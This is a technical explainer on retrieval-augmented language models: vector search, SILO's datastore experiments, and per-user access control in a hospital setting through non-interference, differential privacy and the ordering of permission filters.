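Many vector databases instead use a hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) graph, which Malkov and Yashunin (2016) described in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World graphs*. Each vector is a point with links to a limited number of others, most of them nearby. A search starts at one point, checks the points linked to it, moves to whichever is closest to the query, and repeats until no linked point is closer.

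With short links alone, the search would take many steps and could easily get stuck far from the target. HNSW therefore stacks several graphs in layers. The bottom layer contains every vector, and each layer above contains a small random selection from the one below, so its links cover longer distances. The search starts in the top layer, gets as close to the target as it can, then drops to the next layer and continues from there. With a typical setting of 16 links per vector, about one vector in 16 also appears in the second layer and one in 256 in the third, so a billion vectors would need about eight layers.

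In the bottom layer, the search keeps a list of the best candidates so far and explores around each of them. A longer list gives higher recall but takes more time. Malkov and Yashunin showed that, for an idealised version of the graph, search time grows only with the logarithm of the number of vectors. Simulations on vectors with few dimensions were consistent with this, but did not settle whether it also holds for vectors with hundreds of dimensions, such as text embeddings.

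Adding a record to an HNSW graph is easy because the software only has to find the new vector's neighbours and link it to them. Deleting a record is harder because searches for other records may pass through the deleted point.

### Storage and speed

A kNN-LM needs a vector for every token, and one billion vectors of 2,048 numbers, at two bytes per number, take up about 4 terabytes before compression. An HNSW graph would add 60 to 450 bytes of links per vector, or up to 450 gigabytes in total. Douze and colleagues recommend graphs mainly for stores of up to about a million vectors, and consider clustering the only option when vectors must be compressed to fit in memory.

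Min and colleagues compressed each vector from 4,096 bytes to 64, reducing the total from 4 terabytes to about 64 gigabytes. This kind of compression typically cuts a vector into short pieces and replaces each piece with the number of the most similar pattern in a learned list. In a test with a smaller store of Wikipedia text, replacing the original vectors with compressed ones raised perplexity from 16.4 to 16.8.

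Retrieval in context needs far fewer vectors because it uses one per block instead of one per token. SILO's store of hospital notes contains 519.5 million tokens but only about a million blocks. With two-byte numbers and vectors of the same length, one vector per token would take about 2.1 terabytes, and one per block about 4 gigabytes. An HNSW graph suits a 4-gigabyte store well.

The versions of SILO differ just as much in speed. The table shows how many tokens of Wikipedia text each version processed per second on a single graphics card, along with its perplexity.

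| Method | Tokens in store (millions) | Clusters visited | Perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | none | n/a | 19.7 | 1,828.6 |
| Retrieval in context | 51.2 | n/a | 19.3 | 812.7 |
| Retrieval in context | 204.8 | n/a | 19.1 | 588.5 |
| Retrieval in context | 1,178 | n/a | 18.9 | 419.7 |
| kNN-LM | 51.2 | 8 | 16.8 | 184.2 |
| kNN-LM | 204.8 | 8 | 15.7 | 59.3 |
| kNN-LM | 1,024 | 8 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
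| kNN-LM | 1,024 | 4 | 14.2 | 27.0 |
| kNN-LM | 1,024 | 2 | 14.4 | 45.5 |
| kNN-LM | 1,024 | 1 | 14.6 | 71.1 |
| kNN-LM | 102 | 1 | 16.7 | 560.8 |

With the largest stores, retrieval in context was about four times slower than the model alone, and kNN-LM was about 129 times slower. Visiting one cluster instead of eight made the kNN-LM five times faster and raised perplexity only from 14.2 to 14.6. A kNN-LM with a small store and a quick search was both faster and more accurate than retrieval in context with the largest store. Min and colleagues warn that their machine read from disk very slowly, which slowed both methods, so the ratios could be quite different on other hardware.

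### What current systems use

Current systems generally use retrieval in context, while kNN-LM remains mainly a research method. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues, 2026) describes vector databases as a standard source of context for language models and compares the main products. Weaviate, Elasticsearch and Chroma search with HNSW graphs, and Chroma does so through a shared software library. Pgvector, a PostgreSQL extension, offers both HNSW and clusters.

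Developers choose retrieval in context because it works with almost any model, needs much less storage than kNN-LM, and can search once per question instead of once per token. A hospital would almost certainly choose it too. But SILO's best results came from kNN-LM, so they are weak evidence of how well the hospital's system would perform.

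## Prediction quality compared with training on all the data

A model trained only on openly licensed text predicts news, emails and clinical notes much worse than one trained on a broad web corpus. Min and colleagues tested how much of that gap a datastore can close while the high-risk text stays out of the weights. By their main measure, it closes about nine tenths of the gap. But that figure depends on how closely the stored text matches the test text, and lower perplexity doesn't always mean better writing or reasoning.

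### SILO's main experiment

Min and colleagues tested the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on public-domain text and permissively licensed software and data. They used eight kinds of text, most of them very different from its training data, and built a separate datastore for each from the training portion of the same collection. The datastore for clinical notes, for example, held other notes from MIMIC-III. They again compared the model with Pythia-1.4B, which was trained mostly on text with a high copyright risk and had no datastore. The table shows perplexity.

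| | SILO alone | SILO with retrieval in context | SILO with kNN-LM | Pythia alone | Gap closed by kNN-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| Medical grant abstracts | 19.2 | 18.5 | 15.0 | 11.1 | 52% |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 | 52% |
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 135% |
| Books3 | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 | 28% |
| Enron emails | 13.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 116% |
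| Amazon reviews | 34.9 | 33.7 | 26.0 | 23.0 | 75% |
| MIMIC-III clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 | 210% |
| Average | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 | 91% |

The 91% comes from the averages in the bottom row. Without a datastore, SILO was 7.7 points behind Pythia (19.0 − 11.3). The kNN-LM datastore improved SILO's average by 7.0 points (19.0 − 12.0), or about 91% of the gap (7.0 ÷ 7.7). Retrieval in context improved it by 2.1 points, or 27% of the gap.

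The share of the gap that SILO closes depends on how the results are averaged. SILO with a datastore beat Pythia easily on news and clinical notes, and these wins offset shortfalls elsewhere in the average. If each win counted only as closing the gap completely, the share would be 72%. But a plain average gives most weight to texts with high perplexity, such as Amazon reviews. A geometric mean, which treats a halving of perplexity as equally important everywhere, puts SILO with kNN-LM level with Pythia, at about 9.6 and 9.7.

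Predictions improved a great deal on the two collections of private text. On clinical notes, SILO with kNN-LM had half of Pythia's perplexity. It also did better than Pythia on emails, although Pythia had trained on other Enron emails and SILO's datastore held only 45 million tokens. Both kinds of text are repetitive, since clinicians reuse templates and emails quote earlier emails, and this probably helps. The gains do not keep the text secret, because low perplexity on the emails means that the system gives high probability to the actual wording of private mail.

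The store helped least with Books3, a collection of mostly copyrighted books. One book has little wording in common with another unless they share an author or a setting. In the Harry Potter test, for example, most of the improvement came from the other novels in the series.

### Classification tasks

Min and colleagues also tested the models on ten classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. They added a phrase such as "It was" after the text and compared the probabilities of words like "great" and "terrible". SILO's average accuracy rose from 57.0% without a datastore to 71.1% with kNN-LM, slightly above Pythia's 70.8%.

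Six of the ten tasks involved judging the sentiment of reviews, and the stores for those six contained film or Amazon reviews. With these stores, SILO's average accuracy on the six tasks rose from 59% to 79%, compared with 81% for Pythia. On the task closest to reasoning, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the store lowered accuracy from 56.0% to 55.2%. Min and colleagues picked the best store and settings for each task using validation data, and Pythia had no equivalent advantage. The classification results therefore support only the conclusion that a store of similar text helps a weak model recognise tone and topic.

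### Larger stores

Perplexity fell steadily as Min and colleagues enlarged the datastores, and it fell faster with kNN-LM than with retrieval in context. The trend was roughly log-linear, so each doubling of a datastore lowered perplexity by about the same amount. For kNN-LM on Wikipedia, that amount was 0.5 to 0.7, and perplexity reached 14.2 with a billion tokens.

Pythia scored 9.0 on the same text. If the trend continued, SILO would need roughly 400 times as much stored text, or about 400 billion tokens, to match it. The 20-language Wikipedia in SILO's training corpus has only 37 billion. Min and colleagues wrote in their 2023 preprint that larger stores could likely close the remaining gaps, but in the version published in 2024 they described this only as a direction for future work. A hospital would find it even harder to enlarge its store, because it can't collect more notes about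 its own patients at will.

### The model or the encoder

Min and colleagues tested whether SILO's predictions or its encoding of contexts limited its performance. They substituted Pythia in one role at a time, using datastores of 205 million tokens. Perplexity improved considerably when Pythia made the predictions, but changed comparatively little when Pythia encoded the contexts.

An encoder that has never trained on hospital notes can apparently still index them well. This is encouraging for privacy, because the hospital has little reason to train on its notes just to improve the search. The result also helps explain why SILO gained less from retrieval in context, which relies entirely on the model's own predictions, the weaker part of the system. Models trained on open text have improved a lot since 2023, so a system built on one of them would probably start with a smaller gap.

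### How fair the comparison is

Pythia had no datastore in the main experiment, but it also improves with one. Min and colleagues tested both models with retrieval in context on validation text from two of the collections.

| Perplexity | News | Enron emails |
|---|---|---|
| SILO alone | 21.3 | 14.3 |
| SILO with retrieval in context | 14.8 | 11.1 |
| Pythia alone | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| Pythia with retrieval in context | 8.2 | 6.3 |

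Min and colleagues report that Pythia outperforms SILO even when both use kNN-LM. On news, SILO trailed Pythia by 10.4 points when neither model used retrieval and by 6.6 when both did. On emails, the gap shrank from 6.7 to 4.8. Retrieval closed only about a third of the gap because it also improves Pythia.

The hospital can choose its base model separately from where it stores its notes, so it could keep the notes in a datastore and still use one trained on the whole web. Its patients' notes would stay out of the weights, though the weights might contain personal information from the web.

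The comparison is also limited because Pythia's training data, the Pile, contains text from only five of the eight collections: code, grant abstracts, Wikipedia, Books3 and the Enron emails. On these five, where the experiment compares storing text with training on it, kNN-LM closed 60% of the average gap. Most of SILO's advantage came from news and clinical notes. The Pile has no dedicated news collection, although its web pages include news, and it has no MIMIC-III notes. The clinical result therefore compares a system that can consult a hospital's notes with a model that was not trained on them. It doesn't show whether storing the notes works as well as training on them, which is what the hospital needs to know. The 60% could understate what storage can do, however, since the stores held at most a tenth of the Pile's training text.

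The clinical score also leaves out the masked identifiers, so it doesn't show whether the system can report the right facts about the right patient.

Near-copies of test documents in a datastore can inflate a system's scores, because the system can copy the answer. Min and colleagues removed text that overlapped with the Pile's test sets from SILO's training data, but describe no such filtering of the datastores. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, tested this effect on retrieval in context. When they discarded every retrieved document that shared eight consecutive words with the correct continuation, the improvement in perplexity shrank greatly but did not disappear, so gains in perplexity come largely from repeated wording. The same filtering made little difference to performance on factual questions.

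Finally, each SILO store held the same kind of text as its test. A hospital would have a similar match, because its clinicians ask about the patients whose notes it stores. A general-purpose assistant wouldn't know in advance which store it needed, and the wrong one can make predictions worse. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) found that adding a kNN-LM store of mathematics textbooks to Meta's Llama 2 7B raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.6 to 11.3. Retrieval in context seems less sensitive to the choice of store. Shao and colleagues combined web pages, books, papers and code in one store of 1.4 trillion tokens, which matched or beat every single-subject store on five of six tests and came within half a point of the best on the sixth.

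### Writing with a kNN-LM

Adding a datastore can lower a model's perplexity without improving the text it writes. In *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) added a datastore to a small GPT-2 model, which lowered its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 14.8 to 12.6. The model then continued Wikipedia passages with and without the datastore. Three professional editors and English teachers compared 45 pairs of continuations each, and preferred the version without the datastore 51% of the time. Automatic measures of quality didn't consistently favour either version.

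Wang and colleagues found that the store improved only 42% of individual token predictions and worsened the other 58%. Perplexity can still fall because a large improvement on a few tokens can outweigh small losses on many. Suppose a model gives nine tokens a probability of 0.5 each and a tenth token, a surname, 0.01. Its perplexity is about 3.0. If a store raises the surname's probability to 0.9 and lowers each of the others to 0.45, perplexity falls to about 2.1.

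Long answers create a further difficulty because the system searches with its own output, including any mistakes, when it generates text. In a perplexity test, it always searches with text that a person wrote. Wang and colleagues found that the store's predictions became less certain, relative to the model's own, as the generated text grew longer. They used a very small model and a store of that model's training text, so the result may not carry over to a store of new text. Still, the finding is a good reason not to treat SILO's perplexity on clinical notes as evidence that it could write a discharge summary.

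Researchers also disagree about whether kNN-LM helps with rare words, which matters for uncommon drugs and diagnoses. Khandelwal and colleagues manually examined the cases where their store helped most and found mainly rare patterns, such as names, facts and near-duplicate sentences. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) measured predictions by token frequency and found that the store mainly improved predictions of common tokens, with no improvement for rare ones. Both findings could be right, because a rare fact may consist of common tokens. The newer study is the better guide to rare terms because it measured them systematically instead of examining only the cases where the store helped most.

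### Reasoning with a kNN-LM

Geng and colleagues tested kNN-LM more widely, on 22 datasets with three models of seven to eight billion parameters. One datastore held Wikipedia, news and reviews, and the other held mathematics textbooks. The datastores lowered perplexity on matching text and often helped slightly with simple classification. On tasks that required reasoning, the models usually did better without a datastore. On grade-school maths problems, for example, Llama 2 7B scored 14.8% alone, 13.5% with the mathematics datastore and 12.1% with the general one.

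Their examples show how similar wording can lead the system to a wrong answer. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the model alone correctly answered Tesco. The store contained a sentence in which "Supermarket giant" came just before "Asda", and the combined system answered Asda. When asked for an actor who had appeared in both *Stargate SG-1* and *Twin Peaks*, the system found only text about the *Stargate* cast and replaced the model's correct answer with another actor from that series.

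Better search would solve only part of this problem. Geng and colleagues built stores that always returned the correct answer among the neighbours. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, perplexity on the correct answers fell from 112.6 to 8.9, but the score rose only from 23.6 to 46.4. On an easier multiple-choice science test, accuracy rose from 55.8% to 95.6%. With the ordinary general store, the best mixing weight they found on two of the question sets was close to zero.

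These models had probably already trained on much of the text in the general datastore, but a hospital's notes would be new to them. The study is therefore stronger evidence about reasoning than about new facts. Still, an error like the supermarket one would be just as possible with clinical notes.

### Retrieval in context with larger stores

Retrieval in context can help with questions that a kNN-LM fails to answer. Shao and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B three passages per question from their 1.4-trillion-token datastore. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier* (2025), Fang, Voice and colleagues gave the newer Llama 3.1 8B passages from public training datasets and used a second model to rank them. The table shows both results.

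| Test | Model | Score without a store | Score with a store |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short, obscure factual questions) | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 74.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | Llama 2 7B | 64.1 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | Llama 2 7B | 26.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | Llama 2 7B | 45.8 | 49.3 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6 | 77.7 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | Llama 2 7B | 36.6 | 39.4 |
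| MATH-500 (competition maths) | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7 | 56.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | Llama 3.1 8B | 30.6 | 34.8 |

The largest gain by far is on SimpleQA, where the model mostly has to find a fact and repeat it. Tests that require reasoning improve by 3 to 8 points. Some of the gain on MATH-500 comes from test questions that appear in the datastore, but a substantial part remained after Fang and colleagues filtered the questions out.

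*Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) reports similar gains on reasoning tests for models of 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, using a datastore small enough for a single server. Retrieval can therefore help with reasoning when the model reads the retrieved text, as it would in a hospital's system, and the failures that Geng and colleagues found are largely specific to kNN-LM.

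The model must still be capable enough to use the retrieved text. Shao and colleagues found that Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters stayed close to random guessing on MMLU and MedQA even with the datastore. OLMo models, trained on more and better text, improved on both. But on trivia and search queries, Pythia gained about as much as OLMo for the same computation. Extracting a stated fact from a passage is apparently an easy skill that models learn early in training.

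### Storing text instead of training on it

Most of these experiments used stores that overlapped with the model's training data, so they don't directly test the privacy strategy. Fang and colleagues trained models on a set of public datasets and then had them search the same datasets. On MMLU, a model without retrieval would have needed on average 4.9 times as much training computation to match one with it, and 2.9 times as much at the largest scale they tested. Training had evidently failed to capture much of what the text contained. But the models had also learned language and general knowledge from that text, so a model that had never trained on it might have used it less well.

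Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, came closer to a direct test. They trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on part of a web corpus and placed a different part in the store. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability:

loss = P(N, D) − C × N^(−δ) × (D/N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR)

P(N, D) is the loss, without a store, of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. R is the number of tokens in the store, and C, δ, ζ and η are constants fitted to the results. When R is zero, the logarithm is zero and the store contributes nothing. According to the fitted constants for seven of the nine benchmarks, a store helps most when the model is small or has had little training for its size.

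Larger, better-trained models, by contrast, gained more accuracy on multiple-choice questions from a datastore. A datastore can make the right answer much more probable in a weak model without making it the most probable answer. SILO's perplexity results came from a small model with a narrow training set, so they could overstate how much a datastore would improve its accuracy.

Singh and colleagues also compared stores of new text with stores of text that the model had already trained on. The stores of already-trained text provided 72% to 92% of the benefit of the stores of new text, so most of the benefit came from having the text available when answering. A store is therefore useful even for text the model has trained on, and the hospital would probably want one whether or not it trained the model on its notes.

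The benefit also levelled off as the store grew. A store with one token per model parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain they observed (this figure is unrelated to SILO's 91%). Shao and colleagues, in contrast, saw no clear levelling-off up to 1.4 trillion tokens. They used larger models and much larger stores, and some of their tests required obscure facts, which a bigger store is more likely to contain. Neither result is strong evidence about questions on one patient, where a single note may be enough.

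### Facts, skills, style and patterns

The case for a datastore is strongest for facts that somebody has written down. If a clinician asks when a patient last had a tetanus vaccination, a capable model can read the answer from one line of a note in its prompt. Results on SimpleQA suggest that training on the notes would be less reliable, since a model trained on a huge body of text still can't recall most obscure facts.

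Skills such as arithmetic, reading and weighing evidence have to be in the weights, as Pythia's failure on medical exams shows. A developer can largely teach these skills from text that carries little privacy risk. For example, textbooks and research papers explain how kidney function affects a drug dose, so a model can learn this without any particular patient's notes.

Style falls somewhere in between. SILO's results on clinical notes suggest that a datastore can supply a hospital's abbreviations and stock phrases one token at a time. A few sample notes in the prompt would probably do the same for a larger model. But Wang and colleagues' results suggest that predicting such phrases is easier than writing a good document with them.

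Patterns spread across many records are the hardest for retrieval to recover. Suppose that patients who take a certain pair of drugs tend to develop a mild rash and then, weeks later, liver damage, and that no doctor has noted the connection. A model trained on all the notes might learn it. A system that retrieves a handful of notes per question would use only a few cases, and nothing in their wording would lead the search to group them. None of these studies tested such a pattern, so the size of the loss is unknown. The hospital could look for such patterns with ordinary statistics and add the findings to its datastore, but someone would first have to think of the connection to test.

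## Limiting each user to documents they may read

A datastore can supply a fact from one line of a patient's notes, so the hospital has to control who receives it. Each note in a datastore remains a separate item that can have its own permissions, unlike text in a model's weights. Wutschitz and colleagues at Microsoft used this separation to define a strict guarantee of secrecy between users. They proved that a simple retrieval design provides it, but the proof depends on conditions that are easy to break in practice.

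### Labels and groups of readers

Each document d has a security label ℓ(d), the set of users allowed to read it. Most organisations already keep this information as access lists in their file or records systems. If D is the whole store and U is a group of users, the documents that everyone in the group may read are

D_U = {d in D : U ⊆ ℓ(d)}

where ⊆ means "is contained in". A document belongs to D_U only if its label includes every member of the group.

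Wutschitz and colleagues illustrate this with three users, Alice, Bob and Charlie. In a hospital version of their example, Alice is a psychiatrist, Bob a ward nurse and Charlie a billing clerk. The store holds a therapy note that only Alice may read, a medication chart for Alice and Bob, a supplies bill for Bob and Charlie, and a ward timetable for all three.

| Group U | Documents in D_U |
|---|---|
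| Alice | therapy note, medication chart, timetable |
| Bob | medication chart, supplies bill, timetable |
| Charlie | supplies bill, timetable |
| Alice and Bob | medication chart, timetable |
| Alice and Charlie | timetable |
| Bob and Charlie | supplies bill, timetable |
| All three | timetable |

The possible groups, ordered by which contains which, form what mathematicians call a lattice. Adding people to a group never adds documents. For any two groups U and V,

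D_(U ∪ V) = D_U ∩ D_V

because everyone in the combined group may read a document exactly when everyone in U may read it and everyone in V may read it. Alice can read three documents alone, but she and Charlie share only the timetable.

When Bob moves to another ward, an administrator edits the labels and the next search uses the new ones, so the model doesn't need retraining. The documents Bob can no longer read remain in the store. Deliberately widening a label, as when Alice shares the therapy note with Bob, is called declassification.

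### Non-interference and its proof

Let f(x, D, U) be the system's answer to question x from group U when the store holds D. The model picks tokens partly at random, so f is a probability distribution over answers. The system satisfies non-interference if, for every group U, question x, set of possible answers S and pair of stores D and D′:

if D_U = D′_U, then Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) ∈ S]

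If two datastores differ only in documents that a group of users may not read, the group must get each answer with the same probability from both.

Suppose Charlie asks why a patient was admitted. Each possible answer must have the same probability whether or not the store contains a therapy note about that patient that Charlie may not read. The assistant therefore can't quote the note, and it also can't reply "you do not have permission to see that" only when such a note exists, because Charlie would learn that the patient had been in therapy.

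The retrieval design meets this requirement by training the model only on public data and searching only D_U. The proof is short:

1. The weights come from public data, so they are the same whether the store holds D or D′.
2. The system searches only D_U, so its answer depends on nothing except the question, the fixed weights, D_U and its own random choices. This can be written f(x, D, U) = g(x, D_U).
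3. If D_U = D′_U, then g(x, D_U) and g(x, D′_U) are the same calculation on the same inputs, so they give the same distribution of answers.
4. Therefore f(x, D, U) and f(x, D′, U) have the same distribution, which is the definition of non-interference.

The result holds however the model behaves, because no prompt can extract a document that was never used in the calculation. Wutschitz and colleagues assume an attacker who logs in as a genuine user, can ask anything and has a full copy of the weights.

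The guarantee applies to documents, however, and the same fact may appear in several of them. Bob can't read the therapy note, but if he can read the medication chart and it lists lithium, he can probably guess something about the patient's condition. Public training data, such as a published court judgment, may also contain facts about a patient, and the proof treats those facts as available to everyone.

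### How differential privacy differs

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change a system's output. A randomised system f satisfies it, with settings ε and δ, if for every two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and every set of outputs S:

Pr[f(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[f(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. Suppose a model trained without a patient's record would name a certain diagnosis for that patient once in 1,000 answers, and δ is small enough to ignore. With ε = 1, adding the record can raise the rate to at most 2.7 in 1,000. With ε = 10, the factor e^ε is about 22,000, so the formula rules out nothing in this case. Wutschitz and colleagues write that only values of ε up to 1 are meaningful in theory, although values up to 10 have stopped specific attacks in practice.

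Developers usually obtain the guarantee by limiting each person's effect on training and adding noise, though they can also add noise to retrieval. Both methods still allow some influence, whereas non-interference allows none from documents the user may not read.

Wutschitz and colleagues state that the two properties are equivalent when ε = δ = 0, assuming that each user may read the data they contribute. At zero, the inequality holds in both directions, so the two probabilities must be equal, and changing several people's data one person at a time makes no difference at any step. But the two properties match only if differential privacy is applied just to the data that the asker may not read. Differential privacy at zero for everyone's data would make the output independent of the asker's own data too, and the system could never answer a question from the notes. The assumption that users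 may read what they contribute also suits a mailbox better than a hospital, where staff write and read notes about patients who may never use the system.

The protection weakens when people's records are correlated. If ten relatives' records all point to the same hereditary disease, a limit of ε = 1 per person becomes ε = 10 for the ten together. Wutschitz and colleagues add that each new model trained on the same people's data uses up more of a fixed privacy allowance. Once the allowance is gone, the developer can't train on that data again, even to correct a label.

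In *Position*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argued that private training doesn't suit company data, because useful models often need a large ε and a single secret may run through many related documents. They think protecting all of those documents would take so much noise that the model would be useless in practice. Their argument is based on the mathematics of group privacy rather than on measurements, and they work for Microsoft, which sells a product based on their alternative.

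One clear advantage of differential privacy is that a privately trained model can learn a pattern shared by thousands of patients and make it available to all staff. Retrieval limited to D_U can't show Charlie a pattern that exists only in notes Charlie isn't allowed to read.

### One model per group

A hospital could also get non-interference by training a separate model for each group, using only the documents in D_U. The hidden documents never affect that group's weights, so the same proof applies. But three users form seven possible groups, and 20 users form more than a million. Many of these groups would share the same documents, but changing a label could still force the hospital to retrain several models. Combining separately trained experts can reduce this work.

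At the other extreme, a single model trained on all the notes is safe only for someone who may read all of them. As a compromise, Bhatt and colleagues treat access lists as a network that links each document to the people who may read it. They search the network for a group of people and a set of documents that everyone in the group may read, then train one model on those documents for that group.

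Suppose one model is trained on 2,000 notes that 40 clinicians may all read, and another on 9,000 notes that five psychiatrists may all read. The first covers 80,000 permitted pairs of user and note, and the second covers 45,000. The first is therefore the better choice by number of pairs, though it omits most of what the psychiatrists need. Finding the best combination of users and documents is computationally hard in general, so Bhatt and colleagues start from each distinct access list, collect every document that all its members may read, and add anyone else who may read all of those documents. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, a service that lets companies fine-tune models on their own data, uses a version of this method.

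### The experiment with GPT-3

Wutschitz and colleagues also tested whether searching only permitted documents gives useful predictions. They used GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, and two collections of scientific articles, from the publisher Elsevier and the preprint site arXiv. They treated each author as a user who could read only the articles they had written or co-written. For an article with several authors, D_U was therefore the set of articles they had all co-written.

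The model received the first part of an abstract and predicted the rest. The retrieval systems used that part as a search query and added the closest passages to the prompt. The test covered 1,926 Elsevier abstracts and 50,019 from arXiv, all by authors with other articles in the collection. The table shows perplexity (lower is better) when the model received the first quarter of each abstract.

| | Elsevier | arXiv |
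|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 alone | 10.5 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on all the articles | 10.3 | 13.5 |
| Retrieval from a random author's articles | 10.7 | 12.6 |
| Retrieval from the authors' other articles | 9.5 | 10.4 |
| Retrieval from all articles the authors may read | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Retrieval from the article itself | 7.3 | 6.8 |

The largest gains come from the "all articles the authors may read" setting, which is easier because it includes the body of the article whose abstract the model is predicting. When Wutschitz and colleagues removed that article, retrieval still lowered perplexity by about 10% for Elsevier and 14% for arXiv. These figures are the better estimate for someone starting a new document. The larger gains are a closer guide for a clinician asking about an existing note, because the answer is already in the datastore. Passages from an unrelated author made predictions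 slightly worse, so the gain came from relevant text and not just from a longer prompt.

Retrieval also had lower perplexity than separate models. On 50 abstracts from each collection, GPT-3 models fine-tuned on only the documents each article's authors could read had perplexities of 8.4 for Elsevier and 10.3 for arXiv. Retrieval from the same documents gave 7.8 and 8.0.

The comparison with training on everything is weaker. OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not offer differential privacy, so Wutschitz and colleagues fine-tuned the baseline without it. They reasoned that private training could do no better than ordinary training, so the baseline should do at least as well as a privately trained model. But fine-tuning made the model worse on arXiv, and the service's format forced them to train it to predict the next sentence instead of ordinary running text. The comparison therefore doesn't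 show how well a good privately trained model would do. The experiment also measured only prediction quality, so the evidence for secrecy comes from the proof.

### Parts of the system that all users share

The proof requires labels that separate users. If everyone may query the whole store, D_U equals D for every group, and the definition only requires identical stores to give identical answers. SILO is in this position because its datastores have no per-user labels. They keep high-risk text out of the weights but don't hide it from anyone who uses the system, and a persistent user may be able to extract much of it.

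The encoder must not have trained on private text either. Suppose the hospital trains it on all the notes, including therapy notes that Charlie can't read. Changing those therapy notes would change the encoder, and with it the distances between Charlie's question and the documents Charlie may read. That could change which documents the system retrieves. The effect might be tiny, but the answer would no longer depend only on D_U and public data. The hospital can avoid this by training the encoder only on public text, and SILO's results suggest that an encoder can index clinical notes well without having trained on any.

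Keyword search can break the rule in the same way. BM25 gives more weight to rare words, and search software often measures rarity across the entire collection. Hidden notes that mention lithium would then lower the weight of "lithium" in everyone's searches. A large vector index has similar shared parts, such as cluster centres and compression patterns learned from all the stored vectors. To keep the strict guarantee, the operator must calculate these from public text or separately for each set of permitted documents.

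Some systems also share tools and conversation histories between users. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) note that AI agents often call tools with their own credentials instead of the user's, which may give access to far more data. They also warn that a conversation can carry text from earlier turns without a new permission check. They recommend running every check on the operator's server, because a user who controls the software that performs a check can skip it.

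### Searching first and filtering afterwards

Many systems search the whole store and then remove results that the user may not read. This is easy to build, but it violates non-interference because hidden documents can take the place of readable ones.

Suppose Charlie asks about a patient's Tuesday appointments and the system fetches the two closest documents. In one version of the store, the closest matches are two therapy notes, followed by the supplies bill and the timetable. The other version has no therapy notes.

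| | Store with two therapy notes | Store without them |
|---|---|---|
| Two closest documents | both therapy notes | supplies bill, timetable |
| Search first, then filter | nothing | supplies bill, timetable |
| Filter first, then search | supplies bill, timetable | supplies bill, timetable |

Charlie may read the same documents in both versions, so non-interference requires the same result. Searching before filtering returns nothing in one version and two documents in the other. Charlie never sees the therapy notes but can infer that hidden documents match the question, and could learn more by varying it. Charlie also loses two documents that might have answered the question. Fetching 100 documents before filtering makes this less common, but 100 hidden notes could still fill the list.

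Arceo and Narsing are more lenient, saying that filtering after the search still keeps one customer's text from reaching another, but that it makes search results worse as the store grows. Both claims can be true because their security goal is weaker than non-interference and they exclude timing attacks. A hospital should use the stricter standard, since even the existence of a psychiatric note is sensitive.

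*Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) studies the same problem in ordinary databases. In the unsafe order, P(Q(D)), the software runs query Q on all the data D and then applies the permission filter P. The safe order, Q(P(D)), applies the filter first. For a simple query, such as a request for all patients aged 40, both orders return the same rows. But in the unsafe order, hidden rows can still affect how long the query takes and, in text search, the ranking scores.

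Earlier researchers had used such signals to test whether a particular value existed in hidden data. Espiritu and Cash showed that a legitimate user with a flexible query language can reconstruct entire hidden records. Their tests included a hospital database with a million patient records and rules that limited each doctor to one clinic. Espiritu works for MongoDB, a competitor of the database companies whose products were tested, but the attacks follow from the order of operations and don't depend on an unusual fault. A chat assistant that turns each question into one fixed type of search would limit the queries an attacker could use.

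Databases often use the unsafe order because it is faster. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, can force the permission check to come first, but it then often has to read the whole table instead of using an index. To keep strict secrecy, the hospital must therefore accept slower searches or maintain more indexes.

### Measured failures

Arceo and Narsing found that search with no permission check returned another customer's data in 98% to 100% of their test queries. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of protection for retrieval systems, cites an experiment in which fetching documents first and checking permissions later exposed unauthorised text inside the system in 86.1% of queries. That text did not necessarily reach a user, but a single faulty filter would be enough to release it.

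Early checks did much better. In another study that Liu and colleagues cite, moving the permission rules into the database reduced leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. Arceo and Narsing also report that checking permissions at retrieval eliminated leakage between customers, with negligible delay. They work for Red Hat and tested a framework they had helped build. Liu and colleagues found that researchers in this field nearly always test their own defences and rarely test them against attackers who adapt, so zero leakage in a test is weaker evidence than the proof.

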